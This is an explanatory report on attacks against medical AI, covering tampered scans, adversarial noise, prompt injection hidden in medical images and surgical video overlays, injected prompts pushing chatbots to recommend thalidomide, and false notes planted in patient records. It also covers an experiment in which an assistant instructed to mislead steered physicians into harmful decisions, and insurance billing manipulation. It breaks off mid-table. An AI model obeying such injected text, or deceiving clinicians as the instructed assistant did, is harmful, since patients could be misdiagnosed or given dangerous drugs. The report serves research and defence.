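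Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, diagnosed 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers had added tumours to 30 scans, removed them from another 30, and left 20 unaltered. They then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, ten of them altered. The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan.

| Alteration | Misdiagnosed by unwarned radiologists | Misdiagnosed by warned radiologists |
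|---|---|---|
| Tumour added | 99% | 60% |
| Tumour removed | 94% | 87% |

The figures for warned radiologists come from only 15 readings each (five scans and three readers), so the 60% is nine misdiagnoses. The 94% may also be slightly too high, since the paper's counts by patient give 81 of 90, or 90%. These details matter little next to the fact that the same radiologists, who were competent enough to make only one mistake in 60 readings of unaltered scans, believed nearly everything the software drew.

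The radiologists agreed that about a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all of them needed follow-up. A healthy patient could therefore have had an operation. The researchers also tested a lung-cancer classifier that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. It found cancer in all 30 patients with added tumours and, according to the paper's table, missed it in 26 of the 30 whose tumours had been removed from the scans.

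The researchers also tried a cruder method, pasting ready-made images of real tumours into ten healthy scans. A radiologist who had been warned about tampering identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine tumours fake. Pasting does not adapt a tumour to the surrounding tissue, so it leaves cut airways and mismatched noise.

The researchers also tested whether an outsider could reach the images. With the hospital's permission, they entered a radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to connect a small device between a CT scanner and the hospital network. They then intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the hospital sent without effective encryption. The image archive's supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

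### Attacks on newer medical models

Those classifiers are now old, but newer designs have the same weakness. Many developers adapt a foundation model, a large model trained on a broad collection of images, to particular tasks. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) presents one fixed, faint noise pattern that disrupts several such models for microscope images of tissue. It also works on kinds of data the researchers did not use to make it. Hospitals that bought different products could therefore be vulnerable to the same pattern.

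Models that give written answers to questions about scans can fail too. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) reports that noise added to the images cut the accuracy of normally trained models to about 25%, although they had done well on similar questions without it. Models given adversarial training, the defence that worked best on the loan data, stayed accurate under attack.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) helps explain why the weakness persists. Medical images contain faint patterns that are useful for classification but easy to alter without anyone noticing. Models that relied on these patterns fell to 0% accuracy under attack on all five of the study's image sets. The table shows the balanced accuracy of models with adversarial training when no pixel could change by more than 4 of 255 brightness steps. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each category so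 that common diagnoses do not dominate.

| Images | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 76% | 57% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 84% | 74% |
| Retina scans | 73% | 59% |
| Organs in CT scans | 74% | 68% |
| Breast ultrasound | 75% | 65% |

The defended models were much more accurate under attack, but they still misclassified between 16% and 27% of unaltered images, which would be a poor result for a device that made diagnoses by itself.

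Defences also have to stop attacks other than faint noise. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes a text-guided image generator that makes medically plausible changes to X-rays. Adversarial training helped against these changes too, and helped more when altered images made up a larger share of the training data. The researchers recommend that regulators' tests include such changes as well as pixel noise.

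Medical models can also fail badly without an attacker. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested five models that answer questions about images, using 40 kinds of image disturbance. On one question-answering test, medical models lost less than 20% of their performance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older general model from Google, lost 54%. A wrong answer about a poor image is therefore not evidence of tampering. A model that handles these disturbances well may still be fooled by noise designed to mislead it.

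### The price of a defence

A defence that makes a classifier slightly worse on genuine images can cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevents. Let *r* be the share of images that someone has altered, *g* the accuracy gained on those images, and *d* the accuracy lost on genuine ones. The defence reduces the total number of errors only if

*r* × *g* > (1 − *r*) × *d*, which is the same as *r* > *d* / (*d* + *g*).

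If a defense raises accuracy on altered images from 0% to 60% but lowers it by two percentage points on the rest, it improves overall accuracy only when more than 0.02/0.62, or about 3%, of all images are altered. The share is surely far below that at a hospital that reads its own patients' scans. It might not be for some of the clinics that send photographs to an insurer and have something to gain.

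In 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that general defences materially reduced accuracy. They still opposed withholding vulnerable software until the problem was solved, because patients could benefit from it in the meantime. They preferred to protect the images. A scanner or camera can store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, when it captures an image. If anyone changes a pixel later, the hash no longer matches. Storing the hash does not affect diagnostic accuracy.

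Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the scanner sign each scan digitally. The standard file format for medical images already allows this, but the researchers had not seen any hospital archive using it. Signing does not help if the manipulation happens before the picture is taken, as with a patch on the lens.

### Easier ways to do harm

Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) raised the question of why anyone would manipulate medical images this way when the *Science* article appeared. An intruder who can alter a hospital's scans can probably also delete them, change the written report or lock the whole archive and demand a ransom, none of which requires machine learning. The Israeli hospital test supports this objection, since within ten minutes the hidden device had also picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. A fraudster who needs a picture of a melanoma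 could also send in someone else's.

Many people with a motive to alter medical images already have access to them and don't need to break in. Finlayson and colleagues mention a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. That case involved no altered images, but if an insurer paid only when a classifier confirmed the diagnosis, a doctor like this would have a reason to alter the photographs. A drug company could have a similar reason if software measured whether its patients' tumours had shrunk.

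Swapping in another patient's picture is easier than adding invisible noise to the patient's own, but also easier to detect. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, and invisible noise doesn't change the features that identify a patient. An insurer could look for a swap by comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or by searching for the same image in other claims.

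Hospital security also does not protect images that come from outside. A clinic or patient that sends a photograph for assessment has full control of the file before the hospital receives it, much as a fraudster does in a remote identity check.

With remote diagnosis, there may be no doctor to notice that an image contradicts the result. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had authorised the first software to make a diagnosis from images without a clinician, for diabetic eye disease. Even where a doctor does check, an attacker can choose borderline cases, on which specialists disagree anyway.

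Altering a scan before anyone reads it is also harder to detect than altering only the written report. Any doctor who opens the original scan can see that a false report is wrong, but an altered scan will probably lead to the same error in both the report and a second opinion. A new scan at another hospital would expose an invented tumour, though a patient whose real tumour was removed from the image has little reason to ask for one.

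The objection is therefore strong when an outside hacker adds noise to a scan that a radiologist will read, but weak when the person who profits takes the picture and software alone decides.

Slee (2019), in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, argues that adversarial inputs resemble the workarounds people use to correct a system's mistakes, so the remedies in the *Science* article may do more harm than good. The article itself describes such a workaround, in which a doctor who is certain that a patient needs a strong painkiller words the record so that the insurer's software approves it. If nobody could manipulate the software, that doctor would have no way round a wrong refusal.

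### No documented attack on a patient's scan

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly documented such an attack on a real patient's scan. In 2019 Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". The August 2026 study of chest X-rays still describes malicious use as a theoretical possibility. The closest public example is the scan of the dummy in the Israeli hospital.

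A lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Without a stored hash or signature, a hospital would have trouble telling whether a wrong diagnosis came from an altered scan or an ordinary misreading, since doctors also miss real tumours. A patient whose cancer was found a year late would be more likely to suspect a radiologist's mistake than tampering.

### What the FDA asks of device makers

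The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, including diagnostic software. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on devices that use AI. According to *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft lists evasion and data poisoning among the threats that makers should consider. Suggested protections include adversarial training, checks on incoming data, detection of unusual inputs, and continuous performance monitoring. The FDA also recommends testing how well a model handles "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", whether or not they are malicious.

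None of this is required. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a company that sells security services to device makers. That month the FDA listed AI guidance among its priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026). In August it had issued a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

The agency has finished its general guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), but Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that these recommendations are not binding either. Part of the guidance covers section 524B of the federal law on medical devices, which does impose security duties on makers of devices that can connect to the internet.

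Device makers may feel pressure to follow the FDA's guidance even though it is nonbinding, because they need the agency's permission to sell most such devices. Hogan Lovells, which advises device makers, reports a dramatic increase in FDA questions about the security of AI devices, including some that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm sees these questions directly, but it also benefits when clients worry about them.

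The law also requires device makers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. This requirement could cover a misdiagnosis caused by an altered image, but only if someone connected the harm to the device. The FDA warns that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when a process is highly automated.

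## Hidden instructions and false notes given to medical language models

Plain words can mislead the language models that now read scans and patient records, just as they misled those that check web pages for phishing. An attacker can write in the corner of a CT image that the organ looks healthy, instead of adding calculated noise to the image. Developers are building such models into tools that summarise records, draft instructions for patients and help with triage, according to *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026). A model that reports whether a scan shows a tumour acts as a classifier, although it answers in sentences and usually gives no score.

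### Hidden text in cancer images

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested vision-language models, which take both images and text. They used one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The images were CT scans, MRI scans and ultrasound images of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures of gut tumours, and microscope images of tissue, with three of each. The researchers asked each model to describe the image and list anything abnormal. They then repeated the test with a short added instruction to describe the organ but call it healthy. A doctor judged whether each answer missed the cancer.

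| Model (2024 versions) | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it | Share of detectable cancers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 86% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 86% |

The last column is a calculation from the other two. If a model misses a share *m*₀ of the cancers without the instruction and *m*₁ with it, the share it loses of those it would have found is

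(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / (1 − *m*₀),

assuming that the instruction never helps a model find a cancer. The paper subtracts one miss rate from the other, which gives 67 points for GPT-4o and 51 for Reka Core. Reka Core looks sturdier on that measure only because it missed so many cancers to begin with.

The rates without the instruction are based on 54 answers per model, three for each image, and the rates with it on 81 to 162 answers per model. The abstract gives a total of 594 attacks, but the figures for the four models add up to 509. All the answers concern the same 18 images, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the change.

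Clusmann and colleagues typed the instruction into the request, wrote it inside the image, or wrote it inside another image that the model received first. The first two methods worked on almost every model, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more resistant. The third did less harm overall. They think the model's safeguards may have had a better chance to react once the model had written the instruction out in its own reply.

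They also varied the size of the text inside images and how closely its shade matched the background. GPT-4o and Reka Core missed about as many cancers when the text was tiny or faint as when it was large and clear. Faint text worked much less well on the Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of the cancers with clear text and 14% with faint text. That 14% is below its miss rate with no instruction, so it probably could not read the faint words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate fell from 58% to 33%, which is still about twice its normal rate.

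An instruction typed into the request is doubtful as an attack, because a model that calls an organ healthy when instructed to is following its user's instruction, and the doctor would know what the request contained. It becomes an attack if someone else changes the request before it reaches the model, which Clusmann and colleagues say a malicious browser extension could do. Text in an image can be added earlier, because hospitals often receive scans from outside practices on discs or through servers with varying protection.

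The instruction raised the miss rate for every kind of image, on average by 32 percentage points for ultrasound and endoscopy, 49 for MRI, 58 for CT and 61 for microscope images. The researchers then tried adding a reminder to act ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for malicious content, and doing both. None of these defenses helped three of the models. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical reminder cut successful attacks from 35 in 54 to 15 in 54.

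Even without an attack, these models missed 17% to 41% of cancers that the researchers had chosen for being conspicuous, so no hospital could have relied on them alone. Every image showed a cancer, so the study doesn't show whether hidden text would make a model report a tumour in a healthy patient.

### False readings on surgical video

Some of the same researchers later tried to make models report things that weren't there, as well as miss things that were present. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) used 100 short clips of real operations and colonoscopies. They gave the models eight kinds of task, such as spotting a polyp, a bleeding vessel or a needle still inside the abdomen, or judging the surgeon's skill.

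One version of the attack added a false sentence to the question. The others added a small box to the corner of the picture with a false reading, such as that the software had detected no bleeding. Because the box gave no instruction, it would not count as prompt injection under a strict definition, but medical researchers generally use the term for false information as well as commands.

The table shows how often each model was right, averaged over all the tasks.

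| Model | No attack | False sentence in the question | Box in first frame only | Box in last frame only | Box in first half | Box throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |

Most clips lasted 30 seconds at 25 frames a second, or 750 frames. A box in only the first frame lowered Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 39%, and a box in every frame lowered it to 16%. Half of the clips came with yes-or-no questions, which random guessing would get right about half the time, so the model was largely copying the box.

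The researchers looked more closely at bleeding, using ten clips that showed it and ten that didn't, with three runs of each. A box reporting no bleeding cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the bleeding clips from 100% to 77%, and Qwen's from 100% to 42%. A box reporting bleeding cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the clips without bleeding from 90% to 67%, and Qwen's from 70% to 3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant model throughout, and it sometimes warned that the text on the screen did not match the video.

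Because a surgical team might notice a strange box, the researchers also disguised the false reading as routine equipment information, such as the gas flow during keyhole surgery. This lowered o4-mini-high's accuracy on the bleeding clips to 50%, the same as with the obvious box. The disguise was less effective against the Gemini models, which stayed at 90% or above. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people watching the display are not a sufficient safeguard. Their argument is stronger for a lost needle or sponge than for a bleeding vessel in the middle of the surgeon's view.

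They also asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and quantity of any blood before giving a verdict. The box made these descriptions less accurate too, especially those of flow and quantity. Zhang and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when a model's description contradicts its verdict, for example when it describes flowing red fluid but then reports no bleeding. This alarm would miss cases in which the false reading had already changed the description.

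The team ran the tests in February 2026 on model versions dated between February 2024 and June 2025. They note there is little evidence of how common such attacks are in practice.

### False evidence in conversations with patients

Many people ask chatbots medical questions without a doctor present. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), a South Korean study in *JAMA Network Open*, simulated such conversations. A scripted patient described a complaint, asked for treatment and later asked whether the recommended treatment was safe. In the attacked conversations, software altered the request for treatment before it reached the model.

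Some alterations used details of the patient's case to steer the model towards red ginseng or an opioid. Others supplied invented research reviews or guideline extracts favouring dangerous drugs. In one scenario, the aim was to make the model recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

The study tested three small commercial models on 12 scenarios, running each combination three times with the attack and three times without, for 108 attacked conversations and 108 controls. The models made unsafe recommendations in 102 of the attacked conversations (94.4%) and four of the controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in all 36 of their attacked conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku in 30 of 36.

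Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports the 94.4% alongside the 216 conversations without mentioning the controls. The models gave unsafe recommendations in 106 of the 216 (49%). The newspaper also states that the manipulated advice persisted later in the conversation in over 80% of cases for all three models, but the rates were 86% for Gemini, 83% for GPT-4o-mini and 39% for Claude 3 Haiku.

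Two of the paper's results appear to be swapped. It reports success in 33 of 36 conversations with extremely high potential harm and in 42 of 45 with high potential harm. But it lists five extremely harmful scenarios, which make 45 conversations, and four highly harmful ones, which make 36. The failures it describes fit the list, since Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide three times and opioids for a cough or flu three times. Correcting the swap would raise the success rate in the extremely harmful category from 91.7% to 93.3%.

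The attack succeeded in all 45 conversations in the ginseng category. This scenario has the most obvious motive, since a supplement seller could profit from a chatbot that recommends supplements. Asking for a weakly supported remedy may be less likely to trigger a model's safeguards than asking for a notorious drug.

In October 2025 the researchers ran a separate test on the leading models of the time. It used only the thalidomide scenario and simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. In the other run, it picked up the false information and then corrected itself. None of the three models recommended thalidomide in the five control runs.

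Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 48%, and one scenario may be easier or harder than others. The test shows that strong models could fail this way, but it is too small to rank them.

GPT-6, Gemini 4 and the Claude 5 models have since superseded these three. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of hidden medical instructions on the newer models. Researchers have tested some models from the generation in between, mostly with false statements instead of commands.

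### False notes in the patient's record

A false statement can reach a model inside a document that looks genuine. Omar, Sorin and colleagues published a large test of this in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a summary by their institution, Mount Sinai, they took real hospital discharge notes and added one invented recommendation to each. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The researchers also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short cases written by doctors.

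The models accepted the false information about 32% of the time overall, according to The Straits Times' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*. The rate was almost 47% when the information appeared in hospital notes and 9% when it appeared in Reddit posts. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while some others accepted up to 63.6% of the false claims. The models were also more likely to agree when the person asking claimed to be a senior clinician who endorsed the advice.

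Mount Sinai puts the study's size at nine models and more than a million prompts, but HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* puts it at 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. The Straits Times also gives 20 models.

The gap between 47% and 9% partly reflects differences in the false statements themselves, not only in their source. The Reddit posts contained common myths, which the models' training data probably included many corrections of, whereas the recommendations in the notes were newly invented. A fair comparison would attribute the same false statement to different sources.

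In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to multiple-choice questions and varied the source it was attributed to. When the sentence simply named a wrong answer as correct, GPT-5.4 became 71 percentage points more likely to choose that answer if the claim came from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note. The increase was 53 points if the claim had no stated source, and only 4 if it came from the patient.

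Merely asserting the wrong answer was more effective than giving invented medical evidence for it. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 49% of the time after a bare assertion and 21% of the time after invented evidence. The two open models in the study also followed the assertion more often.

Their questions came from *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark of 10,932 medical questions. It first checks that a model answers a question correctly, then adds one false sentence supporting a wrong answer. Across 11 model set-ups, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the false sentence turned 51.5% of the correct answers into wrong ones. The rate was 69.5% when the sentence was presented as coming from an authoritative source.

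Models that scored better on the original questions did not always resist manipulation better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, answered 83.5% of the questions correctly but then abandoned 65.0% of those correct answers. GPT-5.4 answered 81.3% correctly and abandoned 36.1% of those.

These tests are harsher than most records would be, because they add a false sentence without adding any that support other answers. When Zhou, Zou and colleagues gave the models a supporting sentence for every option, including the correct one, the models abandoned only 18.7% of their correct answers. A panel of clinicians and researchers also checked a sample and judged that the official answer was still right in about 84% of cases, so changing the answer may have been reasonable in some of the others.

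It makes sense for a model to give more weight to a hospital note than to a rumour, because most notes are true and a model that ignored them would be of little use. When Linzmayer and Elhadad added a true sentence, every model chose the correct answer more than 88% of the time. A defence therefore has to filter out false notes without discarding true ones.

### Checking notes against the patient's findings

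Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested whether several models discussing a case would catch a false note that one model would accept. They used two systems in which models take the roles of clinicians, and inserted passages arguing for a wrong answer into questions from US medical licensing exams. The passages were in eight styles, from direct commands to notes claiming expert consensus.

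With Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B as the underlying model, the passage changed 28.7% of a single model's correct answers to the attacker's choice, compared with 26.8% for one of the group systems and 21.7% for the other. With Meta's older Llama 3.3, it changed 60.9% of the group's correct answers and 52.2% of the single model's. Every model in the group reads the same record, so the false note can sway most of them in the same direction before the discussion begins.

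Existing defences mostly look for commands. The best of them stopped both attack styles that gave the model an instruction, but a note citing expert consensus still succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, because it contains only a medical opinion, which is what notes normally contain.

When Sakib and colleagues showed a misled model the false passage separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. They used this result to build a defence that sorts each sentence of the record into findings (symptoms, examinations, test results) and judgments (diagnoses, recommendations, instructions). If a judgment may have influenced the decision, the defence checks every judgment against the findings alone and deletes any that the findings don't support. The system then decides again.

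This cut the share of attacks that succeeded to 4–7% and changed accuracy on unattacked cases by no more than 0.4 percentage points. It was less effective on free-text advice based on poisoned documents, where harmful answers, as rated by a second model, fell from 27–33% to 12–20%. The defence also relies on the findings being true. Someone who forged a blood test result, instead of an opinion about it, would be adding false evidence to what the defence checks against.

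None of these studies measures how likely a false note is to get into a record. Sakib and colleagues do not address the question, and Lee, Jang and Choi begin their tests after a poisoned document has already reached the model. False information can also enter a record without a malicious outsider. Clinicians copy old notes into new ones, so a colleague's honest mistake can come to be treated as fact and mislead a model in the same way.

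The check also depends on the model's medical knowledge, which an attacker could corrupt earlier by poisoning its training text. Developers train language models partly on unverified text from the internet, where anyone can publish. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, researchers replaced some of this text with medical misinformation. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data, or one part in 100,000, significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, according to NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the researchers work. A 2026 review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, points out that the poisoned models could still do well on common medical benchmarks, so a hospital could not rely on a good test score to rule out poisoning. The review considers false text that a model reads during use the more pressing risk for systems that search for documents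 or act on their own.

### When a doctor reviews the answer

The usual response to these findings, which Clusmann and colleagues also recommend, is to have a doctor review the model's output and make the decision. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well doctors resist a misleading assistant.

The experiment involved 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases from this field. Each physician used two versions of the same AI model without knowing it. The researchers had instructed one version to steer physicians towards the correct choices and the other towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed in advance which choices were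 correct and which were harmful.

| | Assistant instructed to help | Assistant instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the misleading assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation, and experience did not clearly protect physicians.

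The 49% figure should not be applied to hidden text in a scan or a false line in a record. The assistant in the experiment was instructed to mislead, and it could choose its arguments and answer objections over a series of decisions. A model misled by a false note gives a wrong answer but has no instruction to defend it. The physicians' results with the misleading assistant also look worse because they are compared with results from physicians using a helpful assistant rather than working alone.

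The result applies most directly to attacks like the one on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which hidden instructions entered at the start of a conversation and kept their influence through all four turns of the simulated dialogue. A doctor whose browser contained the same malicious code would be using an assistant that an outsider had instructed to mislead, much like the one in the experiment.

The physicians' failure to notice is the part that applies to false notes, where the model's answer often contains little that would alert them. Linzmayer and Elhadad checked whether answers mentioned a false sentence added to the question. When the sentence simply asserted a wrong answer, 87% of GPT-5.4's replies did not mention it, and 61% of those replies adopted the wrong answer. A doctor reading such a reply would see a recommendation with ordinary reasons.

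In the same study, a monitoring model that read an open model's reasoning trace (its working notes), with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the corrupted decisions and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. No monitor caught more than 32% from the final replies alone. But the companies that sell the leading models withhold the full traces, so a hospital using one of those models could not run this check.

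Review works best when the doctor looks at evidence that the attacker has not altered. A radiologist who opens a scan containing hidden text or invisible noise can still see the tumour, but a doctor who reads only the model's description cannot. A false discharge note is harder to catch because the doctor may read the same note and find that it agrees with the model.

A hospital could ask doctors to record their own finding before they see the model's answer. This would keep their first judgment independent of the model, but it would lose much of the time the software was meant to save. It would not help if the doctor had already read a false note.

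## Insurance claims and medical bills shaped to be paid

A patient's record also determines what the hospital earns, because American insurers use software to check claims before paying them. Doctors and billing staff therefore already have a reason to choose codes and wording that the software will accept. In *Science* in 2019, Finlayson and colleagues argued that adversarial inputs would extend the existing practice of tailoring claims to pass automated review.

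The article covers images less than the team's earlier work did. Finlayson (2019), in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper*, explained that most machine learning in health care at the time was used by insurance companies to approve or refuse claims on a first pass, rather than to diagnose patients.

### Codes chosen for the software

A US medical claim is mainly a list of codes for the patient's diagnoses and treatments. Some fraudsters bill for treatment that never took place, but the *Science* article pays more attention to subtler cases, such as doctors who exaggerate how long an anaesthetic lasted. Insurers pay for anaesthesia partly by time, so if an anaesthetist earns $50 for every 15 minutes, reporting 75 minutes instead of 60 brings in an extra $50. The hospital's log may show the real time, but software that reads only the claim can't check it against the log.

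Another practice is upcoding, or billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. In their 2018 preprint, Finlayson and colleagues cite evidence that some physicians bill the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time.

Other adjustments fall in a grey zone between fraud and permitted optimisation. The *Science* article gives the example of advice from the Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, on billing for patients who come about obesity. Many insurers refuse claims that combine the codes for obesity and metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that includes high blood pressure, so the Society told doctors to leave out metabolic syndrome and list the separate conditions instead. The patient has every condition on the claim, and the doctor has only left out a true diagnosis that could have led to a refusal.

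Whether this manipulates the software depends on whether the patient's policy covers the visit. If it does, the doctor has prevented a wrong refusal; otherwise, the doctor has obtained money the insurer did not owe. Slee argues that nobody can tell an attack from a correction when the right answer is uncertain, as it often is in medicine. Slee also objects to calling every deliberate attempt to influence a model an attack, because that would include putting effort into a CV. Finlayson prefers a broad definition, under which billing staff who look for profitable codes are already attacking insurers' models, though in a "fairly boring" way.

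Slee also complains that the *Science* article mostly treats doctors as the attackers and neglects insurers. An insurer can also exploit an automated system by routinely refusing claims and paying only the patients and doctors who find time to appeal.

Hospitals are unusually well placed to learn what an insurer's software accepts, because they submit claims every day and see which ones are paid. A card thief, by contrast, risks losing a card with every test payment. According to Finlayson, in 2019 hospitals learned mostly by trial and error. Insurers gave clinicians no formal explanation of refusals, so billing staff guessed at combinations of codes and checked the result. Hospitals spent up to $99,000 per physician per year on this process, and some were already investing in software to make it more systematic.

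### One maternity claim through automated review

US insurers usually pay for a hospital stay according to its diagnosis-related group, a category with one price for the whole stay. A stay with a recorded complication belongs to a better-paid group. Suppose an insurer pays $15,000 multiplied by a weight, which is 0.60 for an uncomplicated birth and 0.72 for a birth with a complication. The payments are

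$15,000 × 0.60 = $9,000 and $15,000 × 0.72 = $10,800.

These amounts are invented, but the code D62 is real. It stands for acute posthemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding, and adding it can be enough to move a birth into the better-paid group.

The insurer's software checks that the codes are valid and consistent with each other. It then estimates the probability that the patient's chart would not support the extra diagnosis. As with card payments, the threshold for review depends on the costs. If a nurse's review of the chart costs $200 and removing the code saves $1,800, a review is worthwhile when the probability is above 200/1,800, or about 0.11.

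| What the claim lists | Score | Decision | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | 0.01 | Pay | $9,000 |
| Birth, D62, blood transfusion | 0.02 | Pay | $10,800 |
| Birth, D62, no transfusion | 0.08 | Pay | $10,800 |

The insurer pays all three claims without reviewing any charts. In the last case, the lack of a transfusion raised the score, but most such diagnoses in the model's training data were sound, so the score stayed below the threshold. If hospitals began adding the code more freely, the model's scores would be too low until reviewers had read enough charts to correct it.

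The claim also leaves out the blood test result that would distinguish a dangerous loss of blood from the normal fall in blood count after a birth, so mothers in either situation can have identical claims.

### A mammogram that changes the diagnosis

An altered image could raise the payment on a claim in the same way, if the insurer let a classifier confirm the diagnosis. *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues, 2023), co-written by an employee of the Italian insurer Reale Group, describes a claimant with a benign breast tumour who alters the mammogram so that the insurer's model reports cancer. The insurer then reimburses the claimant for the more serious illness.

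The researchers used a public collection with 116 abnormal mammograms, 64 benign and 52 malignant, and rotated them to produce more training images. They then attacked their own classifier with the repeated pixel adjustments used in the 2018 experiments on medical images, allowing increasingly large changes.

| Largest change to any pixel | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95.9% |
| 0.001 | 92.7% |
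| 0.003 | 82.1% |
| 0.005 | 69.1% |
| 0.010 | 51.2% |
| 0.015 | 43.1% |
| 0.20 (perhaps a misprint for 0.020) | 39.0% |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.005 is slightly more than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Amerirad and colleagues point out that larger changes fool the classifier more often but are easier for a trained person to spot, so a claimant has to compromise.

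The accuracy figures all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 123. That is more than the 116 original images, so the test probably included rotated copies. If the training data contained other copies of the same images, the 95.9% overstates the accuracy. The figures also combine errors in both directions, although a claimant gains only when a benign tumour is classified as malignant.

The paper gives no payout figures. The trick would best suit a policy that pays a lump sum on diagnosis, say €30,000. Under a policy that refunds treatment, the claimant would also need bills for cancer treatment they never had. In either case, an insurer could ask for the biopsy report, and Amerirad and colleagues expect insurers' checks to work better when other medical data accompany the image. They recommend spending on a defence only as long as it costs less than the frequency of attacks multiplied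 by their average cost. With two successful claims a year at €30,000 each, a defence would be worth buying if it cost less than €60,000 a year.

Finlayson found no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals in 2019. He thought many doctors would be comfortable submitting the most favourable of several images of the right patient, even if they would hesitate to submit another patient's image. Choosing among genuine images requires no mathematics and leaves no altered pixels to find.

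### AI-assisted coding and rising bills

Hospitals can now buy software that searches for billable diagnoses. Some tools listen to doctor-patient conversations and write the notes, and others scan notes and laboratory results for more conditions to add to the claim. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one vendor advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent, from the first day.

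Wennberg and colleagues analysed claims for Blue Cross Blue Shield, a federation of US health insurers. They compared hospital stays between April 2022 and March 2025 and found that use of the anaemia code D62 rose sharply at some maternity hospitals. The table shows the share of maternity stays with the diagnosis and the share with a transfusion, the common treatment for it.

| Hospitals | Anaemia, 2022 | Anaemia, 2025 | Transfusion, 2022 | Transfusion, 2025 |
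|---|---|---|---|---|
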